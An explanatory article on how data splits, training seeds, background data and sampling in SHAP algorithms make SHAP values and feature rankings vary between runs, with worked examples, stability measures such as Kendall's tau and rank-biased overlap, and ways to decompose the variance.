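# How train-test splits and random seeds change SHAP values and feature rankings

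## What SHAP computes and where chance enters a run

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the output of a trained machine-learning model. It divides a single prediction among the model's input features. For example, it attributes part of a patient's predicted risk to age, part to blood pressure, and so on for the other features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and the Python package `shap` is the best-known tool for computing it.

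Analysts often average these amounts over many predictions, rank the features by the result and report the top of the list. That list can depend on chance. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a cancer classifier on gene measurements three times, each time with a different split of the data into training and test rows. All three classifiers reached a perfect F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy), but the top three genes by SHAP value differed between them. This can happen without any error in the analysis, because a SHAP value describes one model relative to one set of comparison rows, and random choices help determine both.

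### The Shapley value and the background data

The mathematics comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it unequally. In SHAP the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ stand for the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

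$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $d!$ orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in output when $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

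A trained model cannot usually run with some of its inputs missing, which means $v(S)$ needs a definition. The common one, which Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, set out in a survey of 24 algorithms, borrows the missing values from a set $E$ of other rows, the background data:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x^b\in E} f\bigl(x_S,\,x^b_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

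Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the explained row's values for the features in $S$, and $x^b_{\bar S}$ holds a background row's values for the other features. For example, a loan applicant might have a good payment history, low savings and a large requested loan. To find the output when only payment history is known, the algorithm keeps "good", copies savings and loan size from a background row, and runs the model on this hybrid applicant. It repeats this for every other background row and averages the outputs. When no features are known, this average is the model's mean prediction over the background data, and when all are known, it is the model's prediction for the applicant. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the two.

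Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only SHAP has three properties together. The contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets a value of zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's value does not fall. This uniqueness applies to a given model, explained row and value function $v$, so a new model or background set has its own unique SHAP values.

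Lundberg and Lee originally defined $v$ differently, as the expected output given the known features, so the values filled in for savings would have to be plausible for someone with this payment history. Such conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so they proposed approximating them by treating the features as independent. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) sorted the existing algorithms by the definition they use. They placed Kernel SHAP among those that fill in values without regard to the known features, and the original form of TreeSHAP among the conditional ones. Two analysts who both report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities, even without any randomness.

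### Four ways to calculate it

The formula sums over $2^{d-1}$ subsets for each feature, which is more than half a million subsets at 20 features. Practical algorithms take shortcuts, only some of which involve random sampling.

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees and tree ensembles to add up contributions leaf by leaf. It draws no random numbers. One form uses background rows and returns exact values given those rows. The other, called path-dependent, needs no separate background set. According to SHAP's documentation, it can use the number of training rows that went down each branch, which the tree stores. Chen and colleagues classify this form as a biased estimate of the conditional version, but it also returns the same values every time for the same tree.

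Kernel SHAP works with any model. It evaluates $v$ for a collection of feature subsets, called coalitions, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the SHAP values. When there are too many features to evaluate every coalition, it samples coalitions at random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) capped each explanation at 1,024 coalitions. That covers all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ coalitions of 10 features, but only a small part of the 65,536 coalitions in the paper's 16-feature dataset.

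Permutation SHAP, which also works with any model, reveals features one at a time in randomly drawn orders, going through each order forwards and then in reverse. According to SHAP's documentation, one forward and reverse pass gives exact values if the model has no interactions among three or more features. Otherwise, the values depend on which orders are drawn, and using more orders gives a better estimate.

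Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network, comparing the explained row with background rows. The resulting SHAP values are approximate, but the method does not sample coalitions, so the same network and background set always produce the same values for a given row.

### From single predictions to a ranking

Each explained row yields one SHAP value per feature. To get a single number for a feature, analysts average the absolute values over the $n$ explained rows:

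$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j(x_r)\bigr|.$$

This is the feature's global importance. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative contributions from canceling. A feature that raises one prediction by 3 and lowers another by 3 has a plain average of zero but a global importance of 3. Sorting the features from largest to smallest $I_j$ gives the feature ranking. Xiang and colleagues add up the absolute values instead of averaging them, which gives the same ranking as long as every feature has the same explained rows. To rank features within a single prediction, Hwang and colleagues sort by the absolute SHAP value directly.

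Sorting features by importance discards the size of the gaps between them. Importances of 0.31 and 0.30 become ranks 1 and 2, just as 0.31 and 0.03 would. Tree models also often give features a SHAP value of exactly zero, and the order of these tied features depends only on the sorting routine.

### Two correct explanations with opposite rankings

Suppose a dataset has two features, $a$ and $b$, that are equal in every row, perhaps because the same measurement was recorded twice. One training run produces the model $2a+b$ and another produces $a+2b$. Since $a=b$ always holds, both models reduce to $3a$ and make the same predictions on any test set drawn from this source.

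For the prediction at $a=b=1$, with background values of zero, the output of $2a+b$ is 0 when neither feature is known, 2 when only $a$ is known, 1 when only $b$ is known and 3 when both are. Whichever feature is revealed first, $a$ adds 2 and $b$ adds 1, so the SHAP values are (2, 1). For $a+2b$ the same steps give (1, 2). Both results match the general rule for linear models that a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background mean.

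The global ranking also reverses. Over any set of explained rows, $a$ is twice as important as $b$ in the first model and half as important in the second.

Each explanation is correct for its own model, since $2a+b$ responds more strongly to $a$. The two models give different outputs only when $a$ and $b$ differ, such as when $a=1$ and $b=0$. The data contains no such rows, but SHAP creates them when it fills in absent features, so a model's behaviour on these hybrid rows has a large effect on its SHAP values without affecting its accuracy.

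Under the conditional definition of $v$, the two models have the same SHAP values. Knowing $a$ means knowing $b$, so either feature alone takes the output from 0 to 3 (if the features average zero), and both models get (1.5, 1.5). But a model that uses only $a$, namely $3a$, would also get (1.5, 1.5), which gives $b$ credit even though the model ignores it. Chen and colleagues cite this behaviour as a reason some researchers reject conditional values.

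### The random choices in one run

A run is one pass through the analysis, from splitting the data to ranking the features. Most of its random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator. A seed is the number that starts the generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers.

The run starts by splitting the data into rows that train the model and rows the analyst holds out. Analysts often make a second, less visible split, setting aside some of the training rows to compare values for settings such as tree depth. Hwang and colleagues, for example, held back a random fifth of their training rows to choose among maximum depths of 3, 5 and unlimited for their decision trees. A different fifth could favour a different depth, and so produce a model of a different shape.

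Training comes next, and its random choices depend on the type of model. A neural network starts from random initial weights and usually processes the training rows in small batches, in shuffled order. Many networks also train with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. In the two-feature example, suppose a linear model $w_a a+w_b b$ learns the target $3a$ by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. Because the two columns are identical, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A start at (0.5, −0.5) ends at (2, 1), and a start at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 2). Both models fit the target exactly, but the initial weights determine which feature ranks first.

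A random forest typically grows each tree on rows drawn with replacement from the training data and considers only a random subset of the features at each branching. Boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, can also sample rows and features. If the subset for a branching contains $a$ but not $b$, the tree can use $a$ but not $b$ there, even if $b$ would have been better.

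After training the model, the analyst chooses which rows to explain. Many explain the held-out rows. Others explain a sample because model-agnostic SHAP is slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 rows with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, or roughly 920 million hybrid rows. The choice of rows affects the ranking even when the model stays fixed. For example, a feature that matters only for a small group of patients will have a higher global importance in a sample that happens to include more of them.

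Chance also enters when background rows are sampled, which can easily happen without the analyst noticing. According to SHAP's documentation, if an analyst gives the Python package a large background table, its standard component for tabular features keeps a subsample of at most 100 rows unless told otherwise. SHAP's *Release notes* first list a log message for this step in version 0.52.0, from May 2026. ModelOriented's R package kernelshap draws 200 background rows at random from the data being explained if the user supplies none and that data has at least 50 rows.

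Drawing background rows introduces approximation error when the rows stand in for a larger population that the analyst has in mind. But Hwang and colleagues stress that the background distribution is also part of the definition of a SHAP value, so changing it changes the quantity being estimated. For example, suppose a linear model $2a+1.9c$ has two unrelated features and we explain the row $a=c=1$. If the background means are 0.1 for $a$ and 0 for $c$, the exact SHAP values are 1.8 for $a$ and 1.9 for $c$, so $c$ ranks first. If the two means are swapped, the exact values are 2 and 1.71, and $a$ ranks first.

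The last source of randomness is sampling within the SHAP method itself. Kernel SHAP samples coalitions and Permutation SHAP samples feature orders, while TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP do neither. Sorting the features into a final ranking adds no randomness.

A single seed in an analyst's script can control several of these draws. A new split changes the training rows and therefore the model. It also changes the explained rows if the analyst explains the held-out rows, and the background rows if they come from the training part, as they did for Hwang and colleagues. When all three change together, an experiment that varies only the split can show how much the ranking changes, but not which of the three caused the change.

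### Reproducible and stable

A result is reproducible if someone who repeats the run with the same data, code and seeds gets the same numbers. It is stable if it holds when the seed or split changes. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible but does not affect its stability. If seed 1 produces the model $2a+b$ and seed 2 produces $a+2b$, an analyst who always uses seed 1 will rank $a$ first every time, and so will every reader who reruns the published code. Their agreement shows that the code works, but not whether $a$ matters more than $b$.

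SHAP's documentation describes the explainer's seed argument as a "seed for reproducibility", but setting a seed does not always make a run reproducible. Hwang and colleagues found that when Kernel SHAP has to subsample coalitions, the seed setting they used did not control all of the internal sampling. Software updates can also change what a given seed produces. Version 0.52.0 of SHAP corrected how Permutation SHAP calculates its budget of model evaluations, so the same seed can lead to a different number of feature orders before and after the update.

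A ranking can be stable under one kind of change and unstable under another. Hwang and colleagues therefore use two seeds, one for training and model selection and one for drawing the background rows, and vary each while holding the other fixed. TreeSHAP on a random forest is the clearest example of the difference. Its ranking never changes for a fixed forest, so its instability is always zero by the measure Man and Chan (2020) used in *The best way to select features?* to compare how much several importance methods vary from run to run. But when the forest is retrained on different cross-validation folds, the ranking differs from fold to fold. Man and Chan judged the zero uninformative about the effect of random seeds and used Permutation SHAP in their comparison instead.

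## How noise in SHAP values becomes a change of rank, and how it is measured

Suppose feature $a$ has an average global importance of 0.30 over many runs and feature $b$ has 0.28. In a single run, both values differ somewhat from their averages, and $b$ outranks $a$ whenever its value is higher. How often this happens depends mainly on the mean difference between the two importances, $\Delta$, and the standard deviation of that difference across runs, $\sigma$. The gap-to-noise ratio is $\Delta/\sigma$.

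### From a gap to a flip

If the difference roughly follows a normal distribution, one run reverses the average order with probability

$$p=\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With $\Delta=0.02$ and $\sigma=0.04$ the ratio is 0.5, and $p$ is about 0.31. Someone who repeats a published analysis doesn't know the average order, though, and can only compare one run with another. Two independent runs disagree when exactly one of them reverses the average order. The probability of that is $2p(1-p)$, or about 0.43 here.

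| Gap-to-noise ratio | One run reverses the average order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0027 |

Papers use "flip rate" for both the one-run probability and two-run disagreement, so a flip rate of 2% in one paper may correspond to 4% in another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses it for the first in its main formula and for the second elsewhere. It also uses the one-run probability, $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, to estimate how many feature pairs two independently trained models will rank in opposite orders. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features (435 pairs), the estimate was 26.8 pairs and the measured average was 36.6. The one-run probability understates how often two models disagree, by a factor of up to two, which may explain the low estimate.

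Error bars on the individual features are not enough to work out $\sigma$, because the variance of a difference also depends on how the two importances move together:

$$\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}(I_a)+\mathrm{Var}(I_b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(I_a,I_b).$$

Suppose two features' importances each have a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs, and their means differ by 0.02. If the importances vary independently, 32% of runs reverse their order. If they have a correlation of 0.9, only 7% of runs do. If one gains exactly what the other loses, as with the models $2a+b$ and $a+2b$, 37% of runs do.

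The same formula works for a single prediction, with absolute SHAP values in place of global importances. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single predictions are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over rows reduces the noise and leaves the gap unchanged. But averaging can also shrink the gap. If $a$ clearly outranks $b$ in half of the rows and the reverse holds in the other half, every single-row ranking can be stable while the global importances are almost equal and their order flips often.

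### How well the formula fits

Caraker and colleagues tested the formula for $p$ on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets.

| Gap-to-noise ratio | Pairs | Predicted flip rate | Measured flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 674 | 0.401 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 261 | 0.227 | 0.229 |
| 1.0 to 1.28 | 99 | 0.127 | 0.151 |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1.96 to 3.0 | 115 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
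| 3.0 and above | 113 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The formula predicts well at 0.5 and above. Below 0.5, where half of the pairs lie, it predicts more than twice the measured rate. Caraker and colleagues call this conservative, which is fair if the aim is to flag doubtful pairs, but the formula would greatly overestimate the instability of a whole ranking.

Lopsided distributions could produce this error. Suppose $a$ leads $b$ by 0.01 in 80% of runs and trails it by 0.03 in the other 20%. The mean gap is only 0.002 and $\sigma$ is 0.016, so the formula gives a reversal probability of 0.45, although the true figure is 0.20. With enough runs, counting the reversals directly is safer. Caraker and colleagues recommend this for Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and set the rest to zero. For boosted trees on the breast cancer data, the normal approximation looked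 reasonable, since a standard test found no clear departure from normality in 412 of the 435 pairs.

In the breast cancer experiment, Caraker and colleagues computed flip rates and a rescaled gap-to-noise ratio from the same 50 models, and the two had a correlation of −0.89. Some of that correlation arises because both are computed from the same importances. When they replaced the importances with random numbers, the correlation was still −0.56.

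The paper also gives a Berry–Esseen bound on the error of the normal approximation. Such bounds shrink as the number of independent draws being averaged grows, but here there is only one draw. With the paper's constant, the bound allows an error of at least 0.47, which rules out almost nothing, so the evidence for the formula is the calibration table.

Passing a significance test on the gap is evidence of which feature ranks higher on average, but much weaker evidence of the order in the next run. Caraker and colleagues divide the mean gap over $M$ runs by $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$ and treat the order as stable if the result is at least 1.96. With 25 runs, a gap-to-noise ratio of 0.39 is enough to pass, but at that ratio a single run still reverses the order about 35% of the time.

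### Measures for whole rankings

Kendall's correlation, $\tau$, extends the idea of a flip to a full ranking. It counts the feature pairs that two runs put in opposite orders:

$$\tau=1-2\times\frac{\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed rankings score −1. In the breast cancer example, 36.6 disagreements out of 435 pairs correspond to a $\tau$ of about 0.83.

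Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, uses the number of places $\delta_j$ that each feature moves:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j\delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Because of the square, one feature moving ten places counts as much as a hundred features moving one place each.

Suppose one run ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them A, C, B, D, E. One of the ten pairs disagrees, so Kendall's $\tau=0.8$. B and C have each moved one place, so Spearman's $\rho=1-12/120=0.9$. Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values for the same rankings, so a Kendall value of 0.8 in one paper and a Spearman value of 0.9 in another may reflect the same stability. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports both for SHAP rankings across five cross-validation folds. On three datasets, the Spearman correlations were 0.84 to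 0.94 and the Kendall correlations 0.70 to 0.83. When the comparison covered only the 7 to 12 entropy features that the paper proposes, the Spearman correlations fell to between 0.57 and 0.66. High agreement over a full ranking is therefore weak evidence that any particular small group of features is ranked consistently.

Kendall's $W$ measures how well the rankings from any number of runs agree. Each feature's ranks are summed over $m$ runs, and $W$ is the spread of these sums divided by the largest spread possible, so 1 means identical rankings. It can also be computed from the average Spearman correlation $\bar\rho$ over all pairs of runs, as $W=(1+(m-1)\bar\rho)/m$. For the two rankings above, $W$ is 0.95. Unrelated rankings give about $1/m$, which is 0.5 for two runs but 0.05 for twenty, so $W$ values from different numbers of runs are not comparable.

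All of these measures give a swap the same weight wherever it happens in the ranking, even though readers mostly look at the top. In a long ranking, the bottom can therefore dominate the score. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) shows this with Wikipedia pages. Ranking them by incoming links and by PageRank gave very similar top-20 lists, but $\tau$ was only 0.75 overall and 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links.

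Vigna therefore gave each pair of items a weight. An item in place $r$ contributes $1/r$, and a pair's weight is the sum of its two contributions. For five features, the ten pairs have a total weight of 9.13, and the swap of B and C has weight $1/2+1/3=0.83$. The weighted $\tau$ is therefore $1-2\times0.83/9.13=0.82$. Because an item's place can differ between the two rankings, Vigna calculates $\tau$ with the weights from each ranking and averages the two results. The Python library SciPy uses this version by default. On Wikipedia, it raised the agreement between links and PageRank from 0.75 to 0.95. Weights that fall off more slowly gave 0.76 and weights that fall off faster gave 1.00, so the choice of weights can affect the result as much as the data do.

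Rank-biased overlap looks at the top one, the top two and so on down the list, and averages the share of features that the rankings have in common at each depth. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe how a persistence parameter between 0 and 1 sets the weights: small values concentrate them at the top, and large values spread them further down. For a complete ranking of $d$ features, Hwang and colleagues use

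$$S=(1-q)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}q^{\ell-1}A_\ell+q^d,\qquad q=1-\frac1d,$$

where $q$ is the persistence and $A_\ell$ is the shared fraction of the top $\ell$. In the example only $A_2$ is below 1. It is one half and has weight 0.16, which gives a score of 0.92. With this choice of $q$, swapping the top two features lowers the score by exactly $1/d$, or 0.20 with five features and 0.06 with sixteen. A score from a dataset with many features will therefore look better for the same change at the top.

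Top-$k$ Jaccard similarity is the number of features that appear in both top-$k$ sets divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores order within the sets. In the example, the top-2 sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, which share one feature out of three, so the score is 0.33. The top-3 sets are identical, so they score 1. The table compares the ranking A, B, C, D, E with three others, each of which swaps one pair of neighbours.

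| Measure | Places 1 and 2 swapped | Places 2 and 3 swapped | Places 4 and 5 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's $W$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weighted $\tau$ | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Small feature sets also overlap by chance. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026) uses a stability index by Nogueira and colleagues that corrects for this. The index is 0 for random selection and 1 for identical sets, and for two sets of size $k$ that share $r$ of $d$ features, it reduces to $(rd-k^2)/(k(d-k))$. The top-2 sets above share one feature but score only 0.17, because two random pairs out of five features would share 0.8 features on average.

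Rankings also need a rule for ties, such as those among features with zero importance. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by a fixed label, such as a document's ID, inflates rank-biased overlap, because tied items then appear in the same order in both rankings. A SHAP ranking that leaves tied features in column order has the same problem. Breaking ties at random adds noise instead. Corsi and Urbano develop alternatives, one of which averages over all possible orders of the tied items.

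Other measures describe features one at a time. One is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a feature's importance across runs divided by its mean. It is a poor guide to rank because it ignores how close the other features' importances are. Two features with independent importances averaging 0.300 and 0.295 and coefficients of 3% will reverse their order in about one run in three. A feature with an average of 0.30 and a coefficient of 20% will almost never fall behind one with an average of 0.05. Man and Chan measure movement in rank directly, by taking the variance of each feature's rank across runs, averaging it over the top $k$ features and taking the square root. They compared SHAP with LIME, a method that explains a prediction with a local linear model. In one of their synthetic datasets, SHAP was less stable than LIME by this measure when $k$ was small, but more stable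 when $k$ covered most of the 40 features. Distances between the SHAP values themselves can also be used, but they can hide changes of rank.

### The same runs, opposite verdicts

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (November 2026), Balfaqih and Arief trained models to predict whether medical shipments went by air or surface transport, using 5,964 shipments and 47 features. For each of six models, they computed SHAP rankings with 20 seeds and compared all 190 pairs of runs.

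Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.917, while a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model averaged 0.76 to 0.79. But the two tree models had the most stable top-5 sets, with average Jaccard similarities of 0.76 for the forest and 0.80 for boosting. Two top-5 sets that differ by one feature score 0.67, so the tree models' averages suggest that pairs of runs usually shared at least four of the five features. A small neural network scored 0.38, which corresponds to between two and three shared features.

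Balfaqih and Arief attribute the reversal to the tree models' long tail of features with almost no importance, whose order is mostly noise. Kernel SHAP may add to that noise, because they ran it with only 400 of the $2^{47}$ possible coalitions. It estimates SHAP values by regression, which is easier when the model is linear. When they checked it on logistic regression, using the model's output before conversion to a probability, the estimates were within 0.000005 of the exact values.

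The tree models, which were also the most accurate, are the better choice here for an analyst who wants to report the five leading features. The lower ranks matter more when comparing all 38 destination countries, because each country is a separate feature. Different models also disagreed more about the top five features than the full-ranking score suggested. After averaging over seeds, their rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, but their top-5 sets had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.44.

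Each run appears in 19 of the 190 comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent and their spread can't be used directly as a margin of error. Resampling whole runs avoids treating the comparisons as independent.

### Separating the sources of noise

Each seed in the freight study changed the split as well as the training, so the 20 runs cannot show how much of the variation comes from each. The law of total variance provides a way to divide it. Let $Y$ be the difference in importance between two features in one run, $S$ the split, $T$ the training seed and $E$ the explainer seed. If these are drawn independently,

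$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\bigl(\mathbb E[Y\mid S]\bigr)}_{\text{split}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_T(\mathbb E[Y\mid S,T]\mid S)\bigr]}_{\text{training seed}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{S,T}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_E(Y\mid S,T)\bigr]}_{\text{explainer seed}}.$$

The first term is the variance between splits after averaging over both seeds. The second is the variance between training seeds within a split, after averaging over explainer seeds. The third is the variance that remains when the split and the model are both fixed.

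Variances add, rather than standard deviations, so the largest source of noise tends to dominate. Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the mean gap is 0.02. The total $\sigma$ is 0.037, and one run reverses the order about 30% of the time. Removing all the explainer noise (0.01) only reduces this to 29%, while removing the variation between splits (0.03) would reduce it to 19%. Fixing the split doesn't achieve that, because the gap then takes the value specific to that split.

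The division also depends on the order of the terms. A training seed may favour $a$ on one split and $b$ on another. The equation above includes this interaction in the training noise, but it would be part of the split noise if the equation started with the training seed. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) avoids this problem in its analysis of prediction error by giving the interaction its own term.

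Estimating that term takes a crossed design, in which every split is combined with every training seed and each resulting model is explained several times. Ten splits, ten training seeds and three explainer seeds require 100 trained models and 300 sets of SHAP values. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used a design of this kind for game-playing agents, with training seeds, maps and repeated evaluations as the sources of noise. Carried over to SHAP, the model is

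$$y_{ste}=\mu+a_s+b_t+(ab)_{st}+\varepsilon_{ste},$$

with one effect for the split, one for the training seed, one for their interaction and a remainder for the explainer seed. With $n_S$ splits, $n_T$ training seeds and $n_E$ explanations per model, the estimates are

$$\hat\sigma_E^2=MS_E,\qquad \hat\sigma_{ST}^2=\frac{MS_{ST}-MS_E}{n_E},$$

$$\hat\sigma_S^2=\frac{MS_S-MS_{ST}}{n_Tn_E},\qquad \hat\sigma_T^2=\frac{MS_T-MS_{ST}}{n_Sn_E}.$$

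The $MS$ terms are the mean squares from a standard analysis of variance. $MS_S$, for example, is the variance of the split averages multiplied by the number of explanations per split. The subtractions correct for the seed noise that remains in an average over a few seeds.

Victor shows how large that correction can be, though for classification performance rather than SHAP values. It ran 10 partitions of a coral dataset with 10 training seeds each. For one neural network, the standard deviation of the performance score was 0.112 across seeds and 0.046 across partition averages. If seed noise is independent between partitions, it alone gives the ten-seed averages a standard deviation of $0.112/\sqrt{10}=0.035$. Subtracting that variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.029 for the partitions, so more than half of the apparent variance between partitions was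 leftover seed noise.

The effect of reusing a training seed across splits depends on the model. In a neural network, the same seed can give the same initial weights on every split, so it may favour the same feature each time. In a random forest, the same seed selects different patients when the training rows change, so the seed's main effect $b_t$ should be close to zero and the training noise should appear in the interaction. With TreeSHAP and fixed background data, the explainer term is exactly zero, so one explanation per model is enough.

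The design also needs a fixed set of rows to explain, set aside before any splitting, because otherwise a new split changes the explained rows along with the model. Caraker and colleagues' breast cancer experiment had this problem because each seed changed the split. They found 162 unstable pairs, defined as those with a flip rate above 10%, but only 102 when they fixed the split and varied just the training seed. They conclude that randomness in the model accounts for about 63% of the instability and the changing test set for the rest. But fixing the split also fixed the training rows, so the difference can't be attributed to the test set alone. The ratio of pair counts also isn't a share of variance, since a small change in noise can push many pairs across the threshold.

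Hwang and colleagues vary one seed at a time. This takes less computation than a crossed design and shows which source of variation is larger around the chosen settings, but it doesn't estimate the interaction between the sources.

Each source's share of the variance also depends on what the analyst measures. Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten paired training seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate between two kinds of agent. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task, 76% of the variance was evaluation noise, and detecting the same difference would have taken about a hundred seeds. Whether a feature is in the top five is also a yes-or-no verdict, and a tiny change in importance can move a feature near the cutoff in or out. An analyst who cares about the top five should decompose the variation in membership as well as in importance.

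Even a full crossed design leaves out one source of variation, because all its runs use the same dataset. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) distinguishes, for estimates of predictive performance, the noise caused by random splitting from the variance due to which data were collected. Repeating the splits reduces only the splitting noise. The same applies to SHAP rankings. A hundred splits of one group of patients can produce very similar rankings even if a second group would produce a different one.

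## How the train-test split changes the ranking

A new split changes the training rows and any preprocessing fitted on them, such as scaling or feature selection. It often also changes the explained rows and the background data.

### What a split changes

A regression coefficient usually shifts slightly when some training rows change, but a decision tree can change abruptly. If two features are almost equally useful at the first branching, replacing a few rows can change which one the tree uses. All later branchings then divide different groups of rows.

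In the freight study, Balfaqih and Arief used clustering to summarise each training set as 25 representative rows, so each of their 20 splits had its own background data.

Changing which rows are explained and which serve as background data can reorder features even if the model stays the same. Suppose a dataset has 72 rows, 57 of which serve as both training and background data, and a linear model gives weight $w$ to a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" in only four rows. If the training set contains three of those four rows, the feature's global importance over the 15 held-out rows is $0.112|w|$. If it contains all four, the importance is $0.070|w|$. A feature whose importance is $0.09|w|$ in both cases would rank below it in the first and above it in the second. The first case occurs in 43% of random splits and the second in 38%.

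The effect of preprocessing depends on the step and the model. Rescaling a feature makes little difference to a decision tree, which depends only on the order of the values. In a penalised model such as Lasso, a feature's scale affects how strongly the penalty acts on it. Feature selection has the most direct effect, because a feature that isn't selected gets no SHAP value in that run. *Integrative analysis of gene expression and phenotype data* (2015) reports that gene sets selected on different splits of a leukaemia dataset had few genes in common.

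### How much two splits overlap

The leukaemia data that Xiang and colleagues analysed has 72 samples. An 80/20 split puts 57 in the training set and holds out 15. Each sample has a 57/72 chance of being in any one training set, so two random training sets share on average

$$57\times\frac{57}{72}\approx 45$$

samples. About 12 of the 57 are different. The held-out sets share only about three of their 15 samples.

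These proportions would be almost the same with 7,200 samples. What changes with the size of the dataset is how much the replaced rows matter. If a quantity has standard deviation $s$ across $n$ rows, its average over $m$ of them, chosen at random, has a standard deviation across splits of about

$$s\sqrt{\frac1m-\frac1n}.$$

With 72 samples, this is $0.06s$ for the training set and $0.23s$ for the held-out set. With 7,200 samples, both figures are ten times smaller.

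The overlap also makes repeated splits look more alike than new datasets would. If a researcher collected 57 new samples each time, the average would have a standard deviation of $0.13s$, more than twice what it is for training sets drawn from the same 72 samples.

Small held-out sets can also differ in their mix of classes. If 25 of the 72 samples belong to the rarer class, an ordinary random split holds out 5.2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Stratified splitting, which Balfaqih and Arief used, keeps the proportions nearly constant. It balances only the variable used for stratification, so a rare feature can still be missing from the held-out rows.

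### Averaging over a few rows

Suppose the model is fixed and, in a large population, feature $a$ has a global importance of 0.30 and feature $b$ has 0.28. Suppose also that the difference between their absolute SHAP values has a standard deviation of 0.10 across rows. The mean difference over $m$ independent rows then has a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt m$, and the formula from the previous section gives the chance that $b$ ranks above $a$.

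| Explained rows | Standard error of the difference | Chance that $b$ ranks above $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.026 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) measured this kind of error in *Confident Feature Ranking*. They explained the same XGBoost model (a form of boosted trees) of bicycle rentals on 1,000 independent samples of 50 rows each. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with the month and working-day features in a different order, appeared in 29.1%. If the normal approximation holds, each sample would need about 470 rows to reduce the rate of the less common order to 5%.

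They also propose confidence intervals for ranks. For each pair of features, a paired t-test compares the absolute SHAP values row by row, with a correction for the number of pairs tested. A feature's interval includes every rank consistent with the significant differences. For example, if a feature is significantly more important than six of nine others and significantly less important than one, its interval runs from second to fourth. The intervals cover uncertainty about the explained rows for one trained model, so a feature with a narrow interval may still change rank when the model is retrained.

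A large dataset doesn't remove this error if the analyst explains only a few of its rows. Balfaqih and Arief held out 1,193 shipments in each split but explained only 100 to save computing time. Fourteen of their 38 destination countries had fewer than 20 shipments in the whole dataset. A random sample of 100 rows would miss any given one of these countries more than 70% of the time, and its importance would then be calculated only from shipments to other countries. This probably adds to the noise Balfaqih and Arief found in the lower ranks.

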